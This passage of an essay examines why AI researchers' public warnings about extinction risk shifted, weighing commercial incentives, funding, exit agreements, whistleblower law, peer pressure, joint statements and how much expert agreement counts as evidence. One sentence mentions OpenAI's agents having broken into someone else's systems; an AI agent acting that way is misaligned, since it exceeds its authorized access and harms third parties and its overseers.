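Ng reversed this in October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were creating fear of human extinction, as Business Insider (2023) reported. He called that fear a weapon for lobbyists who wanted laws that would badly damage open-source AI, according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. Google can easily pay for licenses and audits that might put a startup out of business. That November, Ng's letter to his newsletter's readers, *Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023), urged governments not to stifle open-source development.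 Ng had a financial interest of his own, since he ran a fund that starts AI companies. Hinton replied on X that his leaving Google to speak freely about the existential threat did not fit a conspiracy of big technology companies.

Warnings about AI's dangers might also work as advertising. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity are really saying their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

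A third suspicion is about foundations that worry about AI and pay for research on its dangers. Each story makes predictions:

| Who would profit | What researchers should then do |
|---|---|
| Companies, from calm | Sound less worried in companies than in universities, and speak up after they leave |
| Companies, from alarm | Sound more worried in companies, above all when their employer is raising money or wants rules that would burden rivals, and calm down after they leave |
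| Researchers, from grants | Grow alarmed once worried donors begin to pay them |

### The grants of 2015

After the Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Open Philanthropy, a funder that already took the danger seriously, added $1,186,000. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute announced that it had picked 37 research teams and planned to give them about $7 million. That averages about $190,000 per team.

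AI Impacts was among the winners and received $49,310. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The group ran its first survey of AI researchers in 2016, so worried donors helped pay for some of the best evidence about what the field believes.

The timing fits poorly with the idea that grants led researchers to raise alarm. The money arrived in 2015, and for the next several years the best-known researchers mostly told the public not to worry. Tom Dietterich of AAAI won one of the grants, and eight years later he refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because he thought its questions promoted fear. Russell, another winner, had been warning the public since 2014. The grants were also small compared with what companies offered. Google's parent company spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019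 alone, more than 200 times the institute's first round of grants. Donors' money probably affected who could afford to study the danger full-time, and which questions researchers asked, more than it affected anyone's opinion.

Foundations and companies are also hard to separate. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. LeCun brought up the marriage when he told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push".

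### From universities to companies

Companies have taken over much of the AI research that universities used to do. According to MIT Sloan's summary of a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020. Companies were also hiring away eight times as many AI professors as in 2006. They contributed to 22 percent of the papers at leading AI conferences in 2000 and 38 percent in 2020. Their share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021.

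*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a later study of publication records, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to move to industry, especially to big technology firms. After they move, their work tends to become less novel and less influential.

This migration took many years and continued through the periods of reassurance, complaints about hype and the first mass warnings, so it can't explain why the public message changed within a few months in 2023. But by the end of it, a reporter looking for someone who had worked with the most capable models usually had to call a company's employee, and a company has considerable power to punish employees for saying things it dislikes.

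### Gebru's departure from Google

In November 2020 a Google manager told Timnit Gebru to withdraw the paper that became "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", or to remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked who had objected and why. She wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also told colleagues on an internal mailing list that the company's diversity programs were achieving nothing. On 2 December Google said it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

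Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, wrote that the paper ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient, and that its authors had left reviewers too little time. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Google may have objected to the email as much as to the paper, but its scientists almost certainly noticed that a critic of large language models had lost her job at a company that was building them. The first story in the table predicts cases like this, and it applies to present harms, the subject of Gebru's paper, as well as to extinction.

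### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares in the company's profits they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned.

Sam Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left that spring, though refusing could have cost him $2 million, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026).

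These terms do damage to the public record that is hard to repair. A former employee who said nothing about OpenAI before May 2024 may have had no complaint, or may have had one and kept quiet for financial reasons. Because the agreement was secret, readers did not know that they should give the silence less weight.

### The "right to warn" and California's law

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators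 and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Two years later OpenAI's chief scientist openly signed the request for the means to slow AI down, so speaking out had evidently become less risky, at least for a request that mild.

California's SB 53 turned part of the letter into law from January 2026. It bars companies that train the most capable models from forbidding or punishing certain reports by employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or superiors if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel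 for reports.

The law gives no such protection to an engineer outside the safety teams, or to anyone who talks to a newspaper or posts on X. It therefore helps officials learn what insiders fear, but does little to make insiders more candid in public.

### Anthropic's warnings and its share sale

In September 2026, Anthropic's employees discussed human extinction on X shortly before the company was expected to offer its shares to the public, which revived the suspicion that AI companies profit from alarm. Peck (2026) wrote in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that the timing "raised eyebrows and prompted jokes". Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told her that if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, so optional spending becomes compulsory. He said a company courting investors wants such attention. But Paul Kedrosky,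 an investor, said other investors feared that a frightened White House might take a stake in the company and dilute theirs.

Anthropic then warned buyers in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Securities law requires a company to tell investors what could go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence of a sales pitch. Anthropic still sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and the price ended the day 17 percent higher (DMNews, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026). Nobody can say what the shares would have sold for without the warnings. Anthropic's revenue had grown enormously, and investors told Peck that this growth was what they cared about.

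Scott Alexander considers all versions of the alarm story "clearly false". He points out that the 2024 AI Impacts survey went mostly to academics, and that more than half of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also found a transcript from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, who then had no job in technology, debated the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped competing laboratories could learn to cooperate on safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?"

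The interests of Amodei's company could affect how often he mentions the danger of AI and what he asks governments to do, although he did not invent that danger to sell shares in 2026. Alexander overstates the independence of the people he cites when he writes that Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton had worked at Google for ten years.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, but this is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that they wanted safety laws to hurt their rivals. The bill exempted nearly all small firms, so the burden would have fallen on large companies like them.

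### Sam Altman, 2015 to 2026

Altman has talked publicly about AI risk before and after he had a company to protect. In February 2015 he ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. In a two-part essay on his blog, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it was probably decades away, but called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to dismiss it for that reason. He wanted governments to regulate it, require safeguards beyond a certain level of capability, and have companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. He thanked Amodei in particular for reading drafts.

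In June 2015, Sam Altman predicted at a conference that AI would probably destroy the world, but that "there'll be great companies" first (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). He added that if he were president, he might spend $100 billion on AI safety.

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. He proposed licensing and testing for models above a threshold of capability (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Richard Blumenthal read him the sentence from 2015 and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman gave an optimistic answer about jobs and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, remarked that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He signed the statement on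 extinction two weeks later.

Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described Altman's request for regulation as "a smart maneuver", since a company that expects rules may as well help to write them. Rules with a threshold would also have exempted small rivals, but only until they caught up. However, Altman had asked for much the same in 2015, before he had an AI laboratory to protect.

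In May 2025 Sam Altman told another Senate committee that staying ahead of China would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and he asked for more chips, energy and data centers. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that he had mentioned safety dozens of times in 2023 and now hardly did. The senators wanted to hear about winning the competition with China, and OpenAI had just announced plans to extend its $500 billion data center project to other countries.

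In September 2026 Sam Altman supported slower progress and said it would be worth it to keep up confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). On 30 November he asked for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. He still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Brockman joined him in the proposal, which would require companies to have safeguards in place before each step up.

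Altman's message followed the political mood more closely than it would have if either alarm or reassurance simply brought in more money. In 2023, when senators were worried about danger, he spoke of danger and asked for licenses. In 2025 he needed more money than ever, but senators were worried about China, and he spoke about China rather than sounding the alarm. He returned to danger after his company's agents had broken into someone else's systems. These changes tell us little about what he believed at any point, since he could have given all these speeches without changing his mind in eleven years.

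### What happened when Hinton and LeCun left

Hinton talked about extinction far more often after he left Google, as the first explanation predicts. But he had already raised the possibility while he worked there, and had been pessimistic since 2015. Leaving seems to have made him speak about the danger more often, not believe in it more strongly. He also left within weeks of GPT-4's release, which makes it hard to separate the effect of his new freedom from that of the new evidence.

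LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years, according to Fortune (2025). He became franker about his old employer. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports him saying that the team behind Llama 4, Meta's language model of April 2025, had "fudged a little bit" on its published results by using different versions of the model for different tests.

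His message about danger did not change. In his interview with Forlini, he called the warnings from Amodei and Altman "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He and Ng therefore disagree about whether the companies profit from the warnings, though both reject them.

LeCun's new job makes this a poor test of whether Meta had kept him calm about AI's dangers. He co-founded AMI Labs, which had raised more than $1 billion by the spring of 2026, according to Brown University (2026). Strict regulation of AI research would hurt AMI as it would have hurt Meta, so his incentives when talking about danger stayed roughly the same.

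LeCun's financial interest in language models reversed when he moved from Meta to AMI. Meta was spending heavily on them, while AMI is betting that they will never reach human-level intelligence. But he had already been calling them a dead end for years while Meta paid him, and said he was sure that many people there wished he would stop. He has kept saying so at AMI, where the claim helps to raise money. Since he held this opinion before he changed jobs, his employer did not decide it.

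Few researchers could have done the same. LeCun had a Turing Award and could easily find investors, so his freedom at Meta is a bad guide to what a junior engineer could say. People also choose when to leave, often because they have already changed their minds, and two famous men are too few to generalize from.

### Employees who warn about their own work

Commercial interest does not easily explain what Jacob Coxon said, or why colleagues agreed with him while still on Anthropic's payroll. Employees of a company that profits from calm should have kept quiet, and employees of one that profits from alarm should have said that AI is dangerous but that their own employer can be trusted with it. Coxon accused both of his former employers of gambling with people's lives. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco offices who wanted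 a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed", a claim that seems unlikely to help sell its shares.

In an interview (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), the statistician Michael Jordan said that young people who resign know they will attract attention, that it makes them feel virtuous, and that they claim to give up money when they already have their stock options. Alexander believes Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Both could be right, because AI companies usually grant equity in installments, and someone who leaves keeps the part already earned and loses the rest. Kokotajlo's case is clearer, because OpenAI's terms threatened equity he had already earned.

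A person who leaves a laboratory over safety can expect rewards such as attention from journalists and job offers from nonprofits. But a former employee who still owns shares in the laboratory and campaigns for a ban would lose much of the shares' value if the campaign succeeded.

Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the community of people worried about AI, according to Nolan, and its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly. The explanation that fits best is that many of these people took the job because they were already afraid of AI. Their salaries then gave them a reason to speak more carefully, but some eventually decided that the reason wasn't good enough.

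## Stigma, peer pressure and joint letters as a cause

Researchers may keep quiet about a worry if they expect colleagues to laugh at it, even if they have no employer to please. In 2015, Slate Star Codex quoted a remark by Stuart Russell about senior colleagues who were privately worried, which suggests that some researchers did keep quiet. But Russell named nobody and was campaigning for the opinion he attributed to them, so his remark can't show how many colleagues felt this way.

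### The cost of sounding like science fiction

Russell, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists already expected ridicule when they published their warning in 2014. They wrote, in a passage reprinted on a University of Nottingham blog, that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction". Researchers whose field had been through the AI winters particularly disliked that comparison.

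*Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a researcher who entered the field during the rise of deep learning, describes colleagues who at first openly mocked the idea that AI might cause extinction. By about 2016 most had become polite. When the writer told strangers at conferences about trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and that they worked on, say, computer vision. The writer felt like a cult member being humored. Even Russell's reputation didn't help much, because deep learning researchers dismissed him as a specialist in "good old fashioned AI", the methods that came before machine learning.

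Such slights matter more to a student than to a professor. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* that early-career researchers may avoid a topic they consider important if they think colleagues don't value it and reviewers will reject papers on it.

But the polite strangers in the memoir may have been silent because they had never considered what would happen if AI succeeded, rather than because they were afraid to speak. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell recalled that he had put a section called "What if we do succeed?" in the 1994 edition of his textbook because people in AI weren't thinking about the question much. He supposed this was because success was "just too far away". *Facing AI extinction* (2023), by a researcher with ten years in the field, says that after several rounds of hype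 most researchers had stopped asking the question by 2012 and had narrowed their ambitions to tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the subject again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant, though they often didn't know the arguments themselves.

### Bengio's account of looking away

Yoshua Bengio had considered the danger of AI but still said little about it. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument that people might lose control of machines, but only intellectually. He assumed human-level AI was decades to centuries away, was glad that other people studied safety, and kept trying to teach neural networks to reason, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for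 its failures, and it took him a month or two to be really impressed.

He then had to ask whether his life's work was doing harm. He found this painful because most people want to think their work is good for the world. He believes this wish leads them to brush such thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. By his own account, he was hiding the worry from himself more than from his colleagues. He had only just changed his mind, which may have colored his memory, but the account is more believable because it is unflattering to him.

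Bengio also describes a more respectable reason for silence. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought the conservative response to a 10 percent possibility of a nuclear chain reaction was to play it down, while his colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A researcher who shared Fermi's view of caution and gave AI a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe could sincerely have thought it irresponsible to mention this to a reporter.

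### What language researchers thought their colleagues thought

When members of a group keep quiet about their beliefs, they can easily misjudge what most of the others believe. This is called pluralistic ignorance. Each worried researcher sees calm colleagues, assumes they are not worried, and stays calm in public too, which misleads everyone else.

To test how well researchers know one another's opinions, Michael and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with about thirty statements, with no neutral option. They also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with each one, choosing from five bands (0 to 20 percent, 20 to 40 percent, and so on). Michael and colleagues used each band's midpoint to average the guesses.

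Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years. The results cover only these 327, about 5 percent of the researchers who qualified. Nearly three-quarters of the 327 worked at universities, and 58 percent were American, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main society. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter.

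| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
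| Ethics can conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
| Researchers should use more insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |

The gap between expected and actual opinion was largest on scaling. Respondents expected about half of their colleagues to agree that bigger versions of existing methods would be enough, but fewer than one in five did. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of ever larger models did not reflect what the wider community thought. Researchers learn about one another's opinions from talks, papers and social media, where people with strong or fashionable views are easier to hear. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors on average, by a small margin.

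The survey is weaker evidence of firm false beliefs than these gaps suggest. The average guesses in the table all lie between 47 and 65 percent, while the true figures run from 17 to 88. Respondents who had no idea and always chose the middle band would have been counted as guessing 50 percent. Michael and colleagues mention this pull toward the middle as a possible explanation for the gaps. The difference between a false belief and a blind guess may matter little to somebody deciding whether to speak, though, because a skeptic of scaling who has no idea what colleagues think will still expect about half of them to object, when only a sixth would.

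On AGI, 58 percent of respondents agreed that understanding its development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for their field, and 57 percent thought recent work on large models was a significant step toward it. Respondents chose their own definition of AGI. Their guesses about colleagues' views were roughly right on both statements, and Michael and colleagues concluded that the field knew AGI was controversial. That may be so, but opinion was split nearly in half, so anyone who guessed near the middle would have been roughly right even without knowing what colleagues thought.

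In the same survey, 36 percent of respondents, and 46 percent of women, thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Nearly a quarter of all respondents thought both that such a catastrophe was plausible and that their field would do good overall. Michael and colleagues discuss many cases in which respondents misjudged their peers' views, but none about catastrophe.

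Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction, said there was a common misconception, "even in the AI community", that only a handful of people feared extinction from AI, when many would express that fear privately. He called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The 2022 survey neither confirms nor refutes his claim, since people can want their field to study AGI without fearing extinction.

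### How one person can silence nine

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a model in which each member of a group acts once a certain number of others have acted. He showed that a great deal can depend on whether one person is willing to go second. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to speaking up.

Suppose ten researchers are all privately worried about AI, and each will say so publicly only after a certain number of the others have. That number is the researcher's threshold, and it ranges from 0 for the boldest to 9 for the most timid. The boldest speaks first, which is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 1. Two have now spoken, which is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

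If the researcher who was waiting for one other person to speak waits for two instead, the boldest still speaks, but everyone else stays silent because nobody has a threshold of 1. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten researchers are as worried as before. Yet a newspaper reader would think the whole field was alarmed in the first case, and only one eccentric researcher in the second.

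In the model, a public message can change within weeks even when private opinion has hardly moved. The model may also explain why Russell's warnings of 2014 and 2015 had so little effect on people who worked on deep learning. If they associated him with an older kind of AI, he may not have counted toward their thresholds, whereas Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio certainly would have. ChatGPT probably lowered the thresholds too, because a warning about capable machines sounds less like science fiction to people who are using one.

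Nobody can observe these thresholds in advance, so the model can't predict when researchers in a field will start to speak out. It can also explain almost any outcome afterward, which makes it easy to overuse. It is more useful as a warning against inferring a large change of opinion from a large change in what people say.

The economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when such silence lasts for years. He uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure, and people can misrepresent their beliefs for the same reason. Kuran used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many citizens who privately disliked their governments had supported them in public, so neither the governments nor the citizens knew how many people would join a protest once it began.

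"Falsification" is probably too strong a word for what most AI researchers did, since someone who put the chance of disaster at 5 percent could reassure a reporter without lying. The word fits Russell's senior colleagues better, if his description of them was accurate. Peer pressure can also discourage people from expressing doubts about the danger. In a company where senior people put the chance of extinction at 10 percent, an engineer who thinks the idea absurd has some reason to keep that private.

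### Why letters help, and why the 2023 statement was so short

A joint letter can get a silent group to speak. In the version of the example where only the boldest researcher speaks, two others will each speak only if two other people do. If an organizer collects these three signatures in private and publishes them together, each of the two sees that two others have signed. The researcher who was waiting for three people can then speak, and the rest follow in turn until all ten have spoken.

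The Center for AI Safety wrote that its 2023 statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. Two worried colleagues who read the same anonymous survey both know that some people in their field are worried, but neither knows whether the other is worried or has even read the survey. If both sign a public statement, each can see the other's name and knows that the other can see theirs.

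The statement was one sentence long because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Hendrycks said he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. Such a list would also have attracted fewer signatures. If each of 30 proposals were acceptable to 95 percent of the researchers who are worried about extinction, and their objections were unrelated, only about 21 percent would accept all 30.

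A short text gets more signatures, but readers learn less from each one. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI who knew many of the signatories objected that such wording was bound to create alarm, and that the people who wrote it should have explained what they were afraid of. Connor Leahy, who ran an AI company in London, overstated what the statement showed when he told reporters that it made it "common knowledge" that the threats from AI are real, as quoted in ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. At most, it was common knowledge that several hundred prominent people thought so, and Yann LeCun, who knew this, still thought they were wrong.

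John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, signed in 2023 and again in July 2026, when he was chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms" as AI speeds up AI research. He hoped that the companies would start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Besides reassuring people who are reluctant to speak publicly, common knowledge can help companies coordinate. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did has to believe that they are willing, and that they believe the same of it. A joint statement signed by a thousand employees of competing companies makes that a little easier to believe.

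Other signatories gave reasons that had nothing to do with their colleagues. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock" even after he had spent three years evaluating what AI can do. Stephanie Chan, also of Google, had been surprised every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Surprise and social pressure can work together, since new evidence may give one person a reason to speak, and that person's example may then prompt several others. But people are unlikely to write that they signed because everyone else had, so signatories' comments will tend to understate the influence of peers.

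### Famous names

A less flattering account is that people sign because prestigious people have signed. Economists describe a reasonable form of this, the information cascade, in which people set aside their own judgment because so many others have already acted. Suppose every researcher has a private hunch about the danger that is right two times in three, and the first two say publicly that the danger is serious. A third, whose own hunch is that it isn't, now has two hunches against one and may sensibly agree with them. So may everyone who comes later, whatever their own hunches. Lichtenberg warns that such a cascade can make agreement look far greater than it is. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, was blunter in 2023, saying in an article excerpted by The Living Library that "ghost stories are contagious" and that it is exciting to be afraid.

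Prestige had affected the debate long before researchers signed statements about extinction. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traced how warnings from eminent intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018 shaped the view of AI as an existential threat. He questioned their knowledge of AI, though he considered their expertise in other fields undeniable. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, he argued that Hawking and Elon Musk, who had little or no experience of programming AI, had popularized doomsday scenarios and influenced policy discussions. This is a fair criticism of how the public first heard about the danger, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real, and it doesn't apply to Hinton and Bengio, who helped invent the technology.

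Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher whom Bengio once supervised, did extend the criticism to them. He said in June 2023 that there were too many letters. In VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges 'hero scientist' narrative*, he said he respected both men but warned against glorifying "hero scientists" or accepting any one person's warnings without question. He was also disappointed that recent Senate hearings on AI had produced no proposals for regulating its current harms and little discussion of how to increase its benefits. Cho publicly disagreed with his former supervisor within weeks of the statement, which is evidence that the influence of prestige has limits.

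Reporters greatly amplify the influence of famous scientists. In 2015 they kept quoting Andrew Ng and LeCun as the voice of the field, and in 2023 they turned to Hinton and Bengio. *Diary of a Doomer* recalls that the press was eager to hear from Hinton, Bengio and LeCun once deep learning began to succeed, and that all three played down the risks. Hinton was in fact pessimistic even in 2015, but the account describes fairly well what most readers would have heard. If a newspaper always quotes the same three scientists and two of them become alarmed, two-thirds of its expert quotations change, even if nobody else in a field of many thousands has changed their mind. This may explain more of the change in 2023 than anything that happened to ordinary researchers. Reporters can also make a famous scientist sound more dramatic than he was. Bengio complains that a BBC headline in May 2023 described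 him as feeling "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told anyone.

### Telling disclosure from imitation

Neither a list of signatures nor the threshold model distinguishes people who are revealing an old belief from people who are copying a new one. A researcher who speaks after three colleagues have spoken may have been worried all along but unwilling to speak alone, or may have taken the colleagues' worry as evidence of a real problem.

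Surveying the same people anonymously before and after a letter would give much better evidence, if a trusted third party could match their answers to the list of signatories. People who had been hiding a worry would give a high estimate of the danger both times, people who had adopted the belief from Hinton would go from a low estimate to a high one, and people who signed only to be associated with respected colleagues would give a low estimate both times. Surveyors could also repeat the paired questions from the 2022 survey of language researchers. If a letter mainly reveals what people already thought, respondents should raise their estimate of how worried their colleagues are but not change their own estimate of the danger.

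An organizer could also run an experiment by showing the most famous signatures to a randomly chosen half of the researchers invited to sign. If seeing those names mostly brings in researchers who had already given high estimates of the danger, the names make it safer for worried researchers to speak publicly. If it brings in unworried researchers just as readily, those researchers are imitating the famous signers.

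The AI Impacts survey comes closest to testing whether fear spread through the field by imitation. If it had, the median and average estimates of the danger should both have risen between 2022 and 2023, but the median stayed the same and the average fell. This doesn't rule out imitation among the people who signed the joint letters, who were too few to affect a survey of the whole field.

Some of the signatories had made earlier statements that can be checked. Hinton and Eric Horvitz had both spoken about the danger years before they signed, so neither needed to copy anyone. Bengio's calm remarks in 2019 fit his own account that he came to believe in the danger in 2023. Few of the other signatories were famous enough for anyone to have recorded their earlier views.

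## How much expert agreement is worth as evidence

A legislator voting on an AI bill can't check Yoshua Bengio's reasoning about loss of control, or Yann LeCun's answer to it, so she has to decide how far to trust each man. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to make that choice reasonably: how well the rivals argue, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials they hold, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

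Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, so credentials don't help an outsider choose between them. An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But a drug company always wants a favorable result, whereas people who explain AI researchers' statements by money disagree about whether it pays better to reassure the public or to alarm it.

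A novice can learn a little more from the experts' arguments. Novices usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman considers this a real but inconclusive sign of greater expertise, and warns that a polished debater can give the same impression. Someone who read the 2019 dispute over Stuart Russell's coffee robot could have seen, without doing the algebra, that LeCun retreated to a weaker claim. That is a reason to trust Russell on whether the problem exists, but not on how likely a disaster is.

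Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of which experts to trust. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see who was right. Researchers can build a track record this way on benchmark scores, which can be checked within a year or two, but not on human extinction.

### Counting experts

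Goldman was wary of simply counting how many people agree. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word. The same can be true of less slavish followers, because another person's agreement is evidence only if that person would have been less likely to agree had the guru been wrong.

Suppose a famous scientist would warn of a danger 80 percent of the time if it were real and 40 percent of the time if it weren't. The warning doubles the odds that the danger is real, so a listener who started at even odds should now put the probability at two-thirds. If a former student would repeat the warning 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real, the repetition doesn't change that probability. Suppose a colleague then checks the reasoning, and would agree 90 percent of the time if the danger were real but only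 60 percent if it weren't. The colleague's agreement multiplies the odds by another 1.5 and raises the probability to 75 percent.

Independent judgments can be strong evidence together even when each one is weak. If eleven judges are each right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time.

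AI researchers are somewhere in between. They read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so they will tend to be wrong together. When *n* people make estimates and every pair's errors have the same correlation *ρ* (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the average is as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents. If the correlation between their errors were 0.1, their answers would provide as much evidence as those of 2,778 / 278.7, or about 10, independent people. The 738 respondents to the 2022 survey would also count for about 10, the maximum for a group of any size at that correlation. With a correlation of 0.01, the 2023 respondents would count for about 97. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure how researchers' errors about future machines are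 correlated before knowing the right answers.

The survey's 2,778 answers are still useful evidence of what researchers think, though there are doubts about who replied. A journalist can properly report from it that the typical researcher sees a 5 percent chance of disaster. Concluding that the chance really is about 5 percent also requires assuming that the researchers' mistakes mostly cancel out.

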